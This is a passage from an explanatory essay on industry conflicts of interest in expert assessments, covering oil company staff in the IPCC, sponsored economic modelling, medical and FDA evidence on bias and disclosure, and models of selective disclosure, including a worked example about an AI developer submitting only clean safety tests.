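Michael MacCracken, who was also on Randol's list, had coordinated a US government assessment of the effects of climate change. In a 2002 letter to ExxonMobil's directors (*Michael MacCracken’s 2002 letter to the ExxonMobil board of directors*, Government Accountability Project), he complained that the company had taken no part in reviewing the report and then attacked it in a Washington Post advertisement. On Great Lakes water levels, the advertisement cited only two models, one predicting a five-foot fall and the other a one-foot rise. MacCracken replied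 that the study had used nine models, eight of which showed a substantial fall. If ExxonMobil had raised the point as a reviewer, it would have got that answer before the report was published.

### The economics

Economists have to model the cost of a policy that no government has adopted, because nobody can measure it. The result depends heavily on what they assume about technology and about how well the economy already works. A company that pays for the model therefore has more room to get the answer it wants than it would with a thermometer record.

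In 1991 API commissioned a study from W. David Montgomery, an economist at the consultancy Charles River Associates who had worked for the Congressional Budget Office. He estimated that cutting US emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national income by 1.7% by 2020. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) follows this work and its successors through two decades of American climate politics.

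The firm's 1997 model of the Kyoto negotiations shows how assumptions settled the answer. It worked roughly like this:

1. The economy performs as well as it can without a climate policy, so any limit on emissions must make people poorer.
2. Countries reduce emissions mainly by using less energy, and the model calculates how far prices must rise to make them do it.
3. If the price gets high enough, a clean source of energy takes over. It costs six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case, and never gets any cheaper.
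4. The benefits of avoiding climate damage do not appear.

If a policy costs $100 billion and prevents $150 billion of damage, a model built this way would show a loss of $100 billion. That is the correct cost, but a senator who mistook it for the policy's net effect would vote against a net benefit of $50 billion.

Paul Bernstein, who built the model with Montgomery and another economist, still thinks their cost analyses were sound. But he told Franta that he regretted being unable to tell the whole story, and that leaving out the benefits "served the API's purpose". Montgomery was more confident. When a questioner at a 1993 press conference asked whether another of his API studies was independent work that would stand up to peer review, or something commissioned to meet the client's expectations, he answered that it was "certainly the first". He also told Congress in 1997 that if it had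 to limit emissions, it should use carbon taxes or tradable permits and avoid detailed regulation, a view that many economists without oil industry funding would have shared.

The IPCC made Montgomery an author of two economics chapters in its 1995 report, according to Drilled. Brian Fisher, an Australian economist, was a lead author of the chapter on policy instruments. Exxon, Mobil and Texaco sat on the steering committee of funders for his modelling. There was a case for choosing both men, because few people built global models of climate policy, and a chapter on such models needed someone who knew how they worked.

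The text of the 1995 report does not resemble Montgomery's work for API. The IPCC reported that most studies put the yearly effect of holding rich countries' emissions at 1990 levels between a gain of 0.5% of GDP and a loss of 2%. In 1997, Senator Chuck Hagel told the Senate that Charles River Associates had estimated a loss of 1% a year, rising to 3%, for the same target. The firm's lower figure fell within the IPCC's range, but that range also included gains, which the firm's model ruled out by assumption.

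Montgomery gained a credential he could use in Congress. He testified at three congressional hearings before the Kyoto conference. Drilled reports that when he returned between 2011 and 2015 to argue against climate policy and for lifting the ban on oil exports, he cited his time as an IPCC author every time. He did not respond to Drilled's request for comment. The IPCC had never endorsed his studies for API, but anyone in Congress could understand that he had written for the UN's climate panel, while few members could judge an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily an economy can replace energy with labour or equipment).

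His results circulated widely with or without the credential. Hagel used them to argue for a resolution against the kind of treaty that governments were about to agree in Kyoto, without mentioning that the oil industry had paid for them. The Senate passed the resolution 95–0, so the study probably didn't decide the vote. In 2013 another senator, James Inhofe, called Charles River Associates a credible group that nobody, to his knowledge, had challenged. Franta told The Intercept, for its article *Documents Show How Polluting Industries Mobilized to Block Climate Action*, that the industry's scientific doubters eventually lost their power but its economists didn't in the same way.

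The companies could also influence the IPCC's economics indirectly, by funding literature that its authors would later assess. A special issue of The Energy Journal on the cost of the Kyoto Protocol included work by Montgomery, and its editors thanked two US government agencies, a utilities research institute and about 20 corporate affiliates, including Exxon, for funding. Such funding has more influence in a field that receives little of it, and the social sciences received less than 1% of research funding on climate between 1990 and 2018, according to Truthout.

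### Aramco and Chevron in the latest reports

For the sixth assessment, published in 2021–22, the mitigation group's authors and editors included staff from Chevron, Saudi Aramco, General Electric and Toyota. Mustafa Babiker of Aramco was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on measures that cut across several sectors. A long-serving Chevron employee was a review editor for the chapter on energy systems.

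Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist and a lead author of the same report, told Truthout that this was an untenable conflict of interest. She said that filling in forms does not stop people from having their employer's interests at heart. Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, had earlier told DeSmog that the panel includes people from energy companies and environmental groups because both have relevant expertise. He thought it would be difficult for one author to impose a reading of the literature that colleagues did not share.

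Lynn's argument is stronger for a lead author in a large team than for a coordinating lead author, who has more say over how the chapter fits together. This is why Babiker's appointment as a coordinating lead author for AR7 caused more trouble. His chapter covers policies, governance and international cooperation, according to a summary of Mathiesen's report. Aramco's future sales depend on the policies that this chapter will assess, which makes the appointment a clear example of a conflict of interest.

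Babiker's defenders can point to his record. According to KAPSARC's *Babiker, Mustafa*, he has been a research associate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's programme on climate science and policy, though that programme has had oil company funding too. He has also had support from outside the Saudi government. An Indian research institute, the IPCC's own Bureau and Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, nominated him for the AR7 scoping meeting in December 2024 (IPCC (2024)). He is one of three coordinating lead authors, so he cannot easily write the chapter to suit himself.

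### What the conflict of interest policy does

The IPCC had no conflict of interest policy when Montgomery and Flannery became authors. It adopted one in November 2011 and has amended it three times, most recently in 2024. The policy would cover Montgomery and Flannery as authors today, but not a contributing author like Kheshgi or an observer who speaks at a meeting.

A candidate fills in a form about jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and testimony. The working group's bureau must assess it before the person starts, and authors report changes every year. The usual remedies for a conflict of interest, selling the asset or recusal, work well enough for someone who owns a few shares. But an employee can't divest from an employer without resigning, and a coordinating lead author who withdrew from every discussion that mattered to Aramco could do little of the job.

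In exceptional circumstances, the policy lets an author stay despite an unresolved conflict if the person makes a "unique contribution" and the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. The working group must refer such a case to the panel's conflict of interest committee. If the committee lets the author stay, it must publicly disclose the conflict and give its reasons.

The committee found no conflicts in March 2026, based on a single meeting. It reviewed 46 forms from members of the IPCC's leadership, but for authors it relied on annual reports from the working groups' bureaus (IPCC (2026)). Its report is a few paragraphs long and names no author. Babiker's case therefore passed without the exception or the public explanation it requires.

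Under the policy's wording, a job at an oil company is not necessarily a conflict of interest. One clause ties a conflict to a "direct and material gain" for the individual, and Babiker may well earn the same salary whatever his chapter concludes. But another clause also counts anything that could give an organisation an unfair advantage, and includes a test of whether a reasonable person might question the author's objectivity, as one might in Babiker's case. The working group may have preferred the narrower reading, or it may have agreed on a form of recusal that settled the matter.

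The IPCC keeps its experts' conflict-of-interest forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends, so outsiders cannot find out how it judged their interests. IARC and the ozone panels both publish some information about their experts' interests. Experiments would have to test whether publication makes experts more objective, but it would at least let readers see what the IPCC had decided and dispute its reasons.

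### Did the companies change the conclusions?

On the basic finding of climate science, the IPCC has become steadily more certain while company staff took part.

| Report | Finding on human influence | Oil company staff taking part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence | Kheshgi, on the chapter concerned |
| 2001 | Humans caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Kheshgi, on the science; Flannery, on mitigation |
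| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since mid-century | ExxonMobil scientists, as authors |
| 2013–14 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause | ExxonMobil scientists, as lead author, review editor and reviewers |
| 2021–22 | Human influence is an established fact | Aramco and Chevron staff, on mitigation |

If the companies were trying to hold this finding back, they had little success. The world kept warming, independent groups kept measuring it, and anyone who wanted to weaken the finding's wording had to argue against more and more data. Kheshgi and his colleagues may not have been trying to weaken it. Their published research accepted the science, and they may simply have been useful contributors.

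Readers cannot check the chapters on costs and policy in this way. Nobody has an independent measurement of what the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States, because the United States never ratified it. If an author shifted a chapter's emphasis from one set of models to another, readers would have no observations to compare with the result. The lack of proven distortion in these chapters is therefore weaker evidence that they are sound than it would be for the physical science. The sixth assessment is mildly encouraging, because its mitigation chapters described how fossil fuel interests had obstructed climate policy, even though Aramco and Chevron staff took part.

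A leaked draft of the summary listed "vested interests" among the obstacles to change, but governments removed the phrase before publication. Brulle told Truthout that the scientists had done their job and the political process had then removed the material. A rule against company authors would have made no difference at that stage.

The companies' other successes with the panel also depended largely on governments. The coalition needed "several countries" to get its wording into the technical papers. ExxonMobil could ask for Watson's removal, but governments had to vote him out. When Flannery spoke for the industry without any government's support, he made no progress. Companies can still do harm, since some of those governments were doing what companies had asked. But these cases suggest that a panel that worries only about its authors is overlooking a more important route for industry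 influence, which is through governments.

It is very hard to say what the reports would have looked like without the companies, because there is no second IPCC that excluded them. Saudi Arabia would probably have resisted strong language even if ExxonMobil had never sent anyone, so the industry's wishes are hard to separate from those of oil-exporting states. The surviving documents may exaggerate what lobbyists achieved, as the tobacco papers may. Brulle notes that much about the coalition is still unknown, including who really controlled it. Even if the conclusions grew stronger every six years, they could still have done so more slowly than the evidence justified.

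A researcher could test part of this by going through the IPCC's published review comments, counting how often authors accepted those from company staff, and checking whether the accepted ones mostly made the text weaker or merely more accurate. This would cover reviewers but not Babiker, because coordinating lead authors settle most of their disagreements in meetings that outsiders can't attend.

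## Do conflicts of interest change experts' judgements, and does disclosure help?

Nobody seems to have measured whether experts who write international assessments judge the evidence differently when they have a tie to an interested company. Medicine has better records, because advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote in public and lawsuits have opened some companies' files. Researchers can therefore compare experts with and without financial ties, and they usually find that those with ties favour the company more. It's harder to say how much of the difference the money causes, because a company may hire people who already agree with it.

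### Reviews of passive smoking

Writing a review article is much like writing an assessment chapter. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors scored each review's quality without knowing who had written it or what hypothesis Barnes and Bero were testing. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them.

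Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a review concluding "not harmful" were 88.4 times as high when an author had an industry tie, after adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication. If 10% of independent reviews found no harm, that ratio would mean that about 91% of industry-linked reviews did, which is about nine times the share rather than 88 times. The confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, and the lower bound would still mean about 65%. No other factor they examined predicted the conclusion, so a panel that screened these reviews for quality would probably not have removed the pattern.

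But tobacco companies sought out scientists who doubted the evidence, and some of those scientists would have written the same thing unpaid. Barnes and Bero also counted taking part in an industry-sponsored activity as a tie, and sceptics were presumably more likely to be invited.

One case avoids this problem because it follows a single author. In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review the causes of cot death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares two of his drafts, found in the company's files, with the published article. In the first draft, Sullivan concluded that smoking during pregnancy and smoke in the home after birth were independent risks. He then received comments from Philip Morris executives and met them, and in his final draft he called the effect of smoke after birth "less well established".

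The author changed his mind after the company chose him, so its choice of him can't explain the change. He did add a newer study that had found no effect, which might have justified some extra caution, but it was too small to show much. We also can't tell from a single case how often this happens.

### Sponsored studies and their conclusions

Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, combined the evidence on company funding in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The review drew on 75 papers, most of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

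The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous by the usual measures, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered 409 much-cited trials with company funding. It found that 92% favoured the sponsor when companies had paid for everything, against 80% when someone else had also paid. Here too the difference may be innocent, if the other funders chose harder questions.

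The 2017 review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98). This finding matters more for deciding who should draft an assessment, because it suggests that sponsored authors skew the interpretation even when the results are fixed. It's the best statistical support for accepting companies' data but not letting them write the text, though it rests on only six papers and the interval nearly reaches 1.

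A second review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020), looked at the ties of people who give advice. Across guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, documents by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product (1.09 to 1.44). None of the four types showed a clear effect alone, and the reviewers decided to combine them only afterwards. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared could have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they covered.

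Money may not be the only interest that matters. One study in the review found that guidelines were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening when radiologists had helped to write them. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the difference could be due to chance. But a panel that removes every company employee will still have members whose professions benefit from a particular answer.

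### How drug advisers vote

FDA advisory committees allow a fairer comparison because members with and without industry ties hear the same evidence and answer the same question. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 | 0.03 |
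| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for that company only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The odds ratio of 1.49 compares members tied only to a drug's maker with members who had no ties. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60% of those tied only to its maker would have done so. The same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, later reported a similar difference, roughly 10 percentage points, at a conference, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet.

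The second row gives people who favour seating company experts weak evidence that ties to rival companies cancel out, much as Parson thought the ozone panels' opposed interests did. The lean among members with several ties was too small to detect, but the p-value implies a confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.75, which easily includes the 1.49 for members with one tie. The data therefore don't show that the two groups behaved differently.

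The advisory board result is the most striking, but selection is probably also strongest there. A company is likely to seek advice from doctors who already think well of its drugs, whereas a researcher who runs trials for five competitors was more likely hired for being good at running trials.

An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), found a less clear pattern in 221 FDA meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Members with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug under review. Surprisingly, the effect was clearest among members with ties to the drug's *competitors*, who were 20% more likely to vote for it. Only 11 meetings could be used to study ties to the drug's own maker, too few to show whether those ties made members more or less likely to vote for it. Lurie and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that members with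 ties to any drug company may view the industry more favourably in general. If so, replacing a member who has ties with a like-minded one who has none would change very little.

Lurie and colleagues also recalculated the votes without the conflicted members. Support for the drug fell at 31 meetings and rose at 8, but no outcome changed. A 2015 paper reached a similarly reassuring conclusion, according to Gaffney (2015) in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. However, at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, just outside the period Lurie's team studied, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs from the market.

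The newest review, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), covers 18 studies and finds mixed evidence on whether conflicts of interest affect committee members' votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Much of this association is due to selection, because companies sometimes pay for people who already support the product to travel to the meetings.

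The FDA votes that didn't flip offer only limited reassurance about scientific assessments. A committee of a dozen people can outvote a biased member, and many of the FDA votes were unanimous anyway. Nobody votes on each sentence of an assessment chapter. Someone writes the sentence, and colleagues change it if they notice a problem and have the energy to argue.

### When advisers disclose

Disclosure is supposed to help by warning the listener. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins and found that disclosure could make things worse. The experiment, detailed in Cain's doctoral thesis of the same main title, used 147 students. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion and guessed the value, earning more for more accurate guesses.

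Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups with these advisers, the estimator saw a bold note about this incentive under the adviser's suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Paid for accurate guesses | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
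| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel it is fair to mislead people who have been warned, or may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators moved less than $2.50 further away from them.

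The thesis acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice pushed many guesses towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error grew.

A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate much better. Advisers exaggerated the prices by about $31,000 without disclosure and by $52,000 when they wrote out a disclosure by hand. This time, estimators who were warned discounted the advice significantly more, but still not enough, and they earned over a third less than those who weren't.

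*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reported the house experiment. Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. She found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimators' guesses or accuracy, but when she pooled her results with the original ones, disclosure left estimators financially worse off. In other experiments, she found that disclosure made advice less biased in some settings.

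It is uncertain how much of this applies to a scientific panel. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. A company scientist on a panel is more likely to believe what she writes, in which case her colleagues have no lie to detect. But she also has a reputation to protect, unlike the student advisers in the coin-jar experiments. Reputation may not be enough, since Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations at stake and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse.

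According to Cain's thesis, disclosure should help experienced people who deal with the same kind of adviser repeatedly, such as institutional investors. A panel member's co-authors are somewhat similar, since they know the subject, can look up the studies she cites and may work with her for years. A minister who reads the summary is more like someone buying a house, who has little experience with such advisers. Disclosing a conflict to co-authors is therefore likely to do more good than disclosing it to readers, although most arguments for disclosure are about readers.

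In another experiment in the thesis, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a suggested answer to questions such as the population of the United States, either 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The warning had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the suggestion. If experts behave at all similarly, a company author who writes the first draft of a section will influence it even when every colleague knows her employer and edits with that in mind.

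### Confidential forms, published declarations and exclusion

When experts disclose their interests on confidential forms, as they do for the IPCC, the effect of disclosure depends entirely on what officials do about the interests they see. Readers can't tell from the lack of a published statement whether an expert has conflicts. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines, only one of which had a conflict of interest statement, but the researchers found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors. Confidentiality might encourage experts to disclose more, but none of these studies tested that.

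Published declarations let outsiders check whether experts' interests affect their judgements. Pham-Kanter and Lurie's team could do their research only because the FDA makes its advisory committee members' interests public, and nobody could do the same for the IPCC. Publication seems less effective at changing behaviour. When the FDA began to require more detailed disclosure in 2002, members supplied nearly all the details it asked for, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The FDA did not ask for the names of competing companies, and the share of disclosures that gave them fell from 54% to 1%.

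A declaration can also be true but leave out the important part. Sullivan's article acknowledged money from Philip Morris but not the company's comments on his draft. A panel would learn more if it asked authors who has read or commented on their text, not only who pays them.

Only exclusion or recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict, so neither depends on other people discounting that person's advice correctly. But both can deprive a panel of knowledge it needs. One FDA committee considered a diabetes drug's effects on the heart without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Still, 7 of the 16 committees that Lurie's team studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so independent experts were often available. Such experts may be scarcer in a field where a few companies employ many of the specialists.

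Organisations don't always follow their exclusion rules either. A 2016 study, *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, looked at 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members declared company ties. Excluded experts can also still speak at a committee's meetings. One FDA adviser was recused from a meeting because he had invented a competing product, but he gave a presentation in its public session.

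Officials also need to explain their decisions about conflicts of interest. The US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest* found that the FDA's reviews of its opioid committees had led to recusals, a waiver and public disclosures, but that the agency had not shared how it decides some cases. Explaining decisions is probably the hardest part to get right, since the FDA has this gap even though it publishes far more than the IPCC does.

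The evidence justifies keeping people with a tie to an interested company out of the drafting and the final judgement, since little is lost when a colleague can do the job instead, but it doesn't show how much better the conclusions would be. Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on policies against funding bias in medicine and called for more tests of policies other than disclosure.

### What would settle it for an international panel

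The FDA's existing records could help to separate the effect of money from that of prior opinion. A researcher could compare the same committee member's votes before and after he acquired a tie. If companies merely hire people who agree with them, his earlier votes should already have favoured them. This comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a doctor might come to favour a company's drugs and then start working for it.

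For a panel, the best test would be an experiment. Researchers would pick questions that large studies are about to answer, and ask company and independent experts to write down privately how likely each answer is. They would then assign the experts at random to small panels of four kinds:

- panels with no company expert;
- panels where a company expert drafts the text and only the organisers know of the conflict;
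- panels where a company expert drafts and everyone knows;
- panels where a company expert answers questions but doesn't draft or decide.

Each panel would agree on a probability, and the researchers would measure how far it had moved from the members' private estimates and, later, how close it came to the truth. The private estimates would show what the company experts believed before they joined, so nobody could attribute the whole effect to selection. Asking for probabilities also keeps the experiment affordable, because with yes-or-no answers, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of panels answering yes would take nearly 400 panels of each kind.

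The IPCC could ask each author to privately rate their confidence in every finding before the chapter team agrees on a level. A researcher with confidential access to the conflict of interest forms could then check whether authors with company ties started out less confident than the others, and whether the chapter's final confidence levels were closer to their ratings than to everyone else's.

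## Can a panel correct for evidence that a company has selected?

A panel that keeps company staff out of the drafting can still be misled by selective disclosure, and it usually can't make the company share the rest of its results. So it matters whether the panel's experts can work out roughly what the missing results contain from what the company did and didn't share.

### Why hiding bad results should not pay

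Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, argued in 1981 that under the right conditions hiding bad results is pointless. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about his product. He can keep any of them back but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and interprets his silence accordingly. With a panel in place of the buyer, and several companies with better or worse test results in place of the salesman, the argument goes like this:

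1. The company with the best results publishes everything, because staying silent would leave the panel to confuse it with worse companies.
2. The panel now knows that no silent company has the best results, so it thinks less of all of them.
3. The company with the next-best results is now better off publishing too, which lowers the panel's opinion of the remaining companies again.
4. This continues until only the company with the worst results has any reason to stay silent, and its silence gives it away.

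In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always show everything, so he hides data only if the buyer's opinion of the product will still be at least as high as the full data would justify. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to show is right on average. Since the buyer's opinion is never too low, it can never be too high either, or it would be too high on average.

The argument holds only under certain conditions. Teaching notes from Duke University (2025) list the main ones: the company always has information, everyone knows that it does, and disclosure costs nothing. A company might withhold a good test result if the report contains trade secrets. The company must also care what the panel thinks, because a company that expects no consequences from a bad report can stay silent.

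The condition most likely to fail is that everyone knows what evidence the company has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm goes on to earn. Dye argued that investors can't be sure a manager has a forecast at all. Some silent managers have nothing to report, so investors would be wrong to assume the worst about all of them, and managers with bad news can hide among those with no news. Milgrom recognised that his own model left this case out, because its buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a salesman whose stock of data the buyer couldn't check, but didn't pursue it.

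### Five clean test results

Suppose an AI model is either safe or risky, and a panel thinks the two equally likely. A test shows a problem with probability 0.1 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is risky. The developer submits five results, all clean.

The panel calculates how likely the evidence would be if the model were safe and if it were risky. Because the panel started with equal odds, the probability that the model is safe is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

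| What happened | Chance if safe | Chance if risky | Probability that the model is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company ran five tests and all were clean | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.6⁵ = 0.078 | 0.590 ÷ 0.668 = 88% |
| The company ran ten tests and always submits five clean ones if it has them | 0.9999 | 0.834 | 0.9999 ÷ 1.834 = 55% |
| The company reported all ten tests, and five showed problems | 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0015 | 252 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 0.2007 | 0.0015 ÷ 0.2022 = 0.7% |

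(The 252 is the number of ways to pick which five of the ten tests showed problems.)

The middle row gives the chance of getting *at least* five clean results out of ten. A safe model almost always gets that many, but a risky one does so 83% of the time, since it passes six tests in ten on average. Five clean results therefore hardly help the panel distinguish the two, and would be practically no help if the company had run twenty tests.

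A panel that takes the five results at face value greatly overestimates the probability of safety. A panel that knows how the company selects results, and allows for it, puts the probability at 55%, which is correct given the evidence it has. But if the other five tests did show problems, the full evidence puts the probability below 1%. Correcting for selection keeps the panel from being overconfident, but it can't recover the information in the missing results.

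Grossman and Milgrom would reply that a panel which knows about all ten tests needn't leave its estimate at 55%. A company that published all ten results would get 98% if it had no problems, 91% if it had one, and 62% if it had two. These are all higher than 55%, so these companies publish everything. The panel then knows that any company still submitting only five clean results had at least three problems, and its estimate for them falls to about 10%. A company with three problems would get 21% by publishing everything, so it does, and then so does a company with four. Only a company with five problems still hides results, and the panel correctly puts its model at 0.7%.

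Now suppose the panel thinks it equally likely that the company ran five tests or ten. Companies that ran ten and found two problems or fewer still publish everything. Those that found three, four or five now hide them, because a submission of five clean results might have come from a company that ran only five tests. The panel's best estimate for such a submission is 47%. The estimate for a company with five problems therefore rises from 0.7% to 47%, while the estimate for an honest company that ran five tests and passed them all falls from 88% to 47%. The honest company can't prove that it didn't run another five, so it has a good reason to want an outside record of how many tests it runs.

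Milgrom also considered a buyer who can only take in a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports his best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This is essentially the calculation that gives 55%. An annual panel that asks each company for a short submission to save time creates this problem itself, because it encourages the company to pick its best results even if it would have sent everything. It would be much better for the panel to get a list of all the tests and choose five at random. If those five were clean, the panel could believe the 88%.

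The panel's task is easier in this example than in practice, because the panel knows exactly how often safe and risky models fail the test, and the tests are independent. With real tests, it would have to estimate the failure rates and how much the results depend on one another.

### Misleading people with true results

The people in these examples are very good at statistics and very suspicious. Philosophers of science have used computer simulations of a scientific community to study what happens when scientists are less suspicious. In the basic version, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works 50% of the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, tries the treatment they favour on some patients, and shares the results with their neighbours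 in the network. Everyone then updates their opinion by Bayes' rule. Usually the whole community ends up preferring B, but an early run of bad luck can make everyone abandon it permanently.

*The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models a scientific community in which one participant never changes his mind. He doesn't invent data, but his experiments are set up so that they tend to favour the wrong treatment, much as a company might test a chemical on a strain of mouse that rarely gets tumours. The honest scientists treat his results as ordinary evidence. Because he never stops producing them, the community never settles on the truth, however much good evidence the others gather.

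Holman and Bruner looked at two remedies, one of which lets the scientists choose whom to trust. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) says that honest scientists in the biased-participant model do better if they talk to each other a lot and can ignore results that look too unlikely given what they already believe. Ignoring unlikely results works better when studies are large. If a treatment works 55% of the time, a biased laboratory that finds 45% is hard to spot in studies of ten patients, because four or five successes out of ten is common. In a study of 1,000 patients, 450 successes would be more than six standard deviations below the expected 550.

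Comparing a source's results with everyone else's cannot distinguish a lone scientist who is right from a biased one. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently split. And a company's results cannot be compared with anyone else's if only the company runs the tests.

Weatherall and colleagues' own model is closer to an assessment because it adds policymakers, who do no research and learn from scientists. The policymakers start out doubtful about B, giving it on average a 25% chance of being better. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that happen to favour A. All the results are real, and the propagandist doesn't influence any scientist. Even so, the policymakers often became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists became 99% sure of B.

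Selective sharing works because small studies often give the wrong result. If treatment B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will have fewer than five successes and appear to favour A. With twenty scientists testing B, the propagandist gets about five such studies in every round. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in 1,000 would appear to favour A, and the propagandist would have almost none to pass on.

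The policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists, when the difference between the treatments was larger and when each study was bigger. Having more scientists in the field didn't reliably help, because if a policymaker still listened to only five of them, the extra scientists mostly produced more stray results for the propagandist to use. A long debate could make things worse when the propagandist was winning, because it gave him more time.

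In another version, the propagandist runs his own studies using sound methods but publishes only those that favour A. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies. B would fail in about 450 of them, and if he published only those, B would seem never to work. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly produce evidence for B. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is still often the better strategy, because it costs less and attracts less suspicion.

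They also describe how a company can bias research without hiding anything, by funding honest scientists whose methods happen to suit it. Some industry-funded studies of a class of heart drugs measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and found that they did. Later studies measured deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. A complete list of the heartbeat studies would not have revealed the problem, because each one was accurate about what it measured.

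These simulations show that such strategies can work, but they don't measure how much the strategies contributed to the delay over tobacco, for which Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians. The simulated policymakers are rather gullible, because they treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's, the same mistake that lies behind the 88% in the worked example. Real panels fall somewhere between these policymakers and Milgrom's buyer. The propagandist was also weaker when policymakers counted each result only once, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists.

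In a competent assessment, the authors search the whole literature, which amounts to listening to every scientist, and count each study once. This protects well against a lobbyist who sends round his favourite papers, but much less well against a company that leaves studies unpublished, because a literature search can't find them.

### Registering clinical trials

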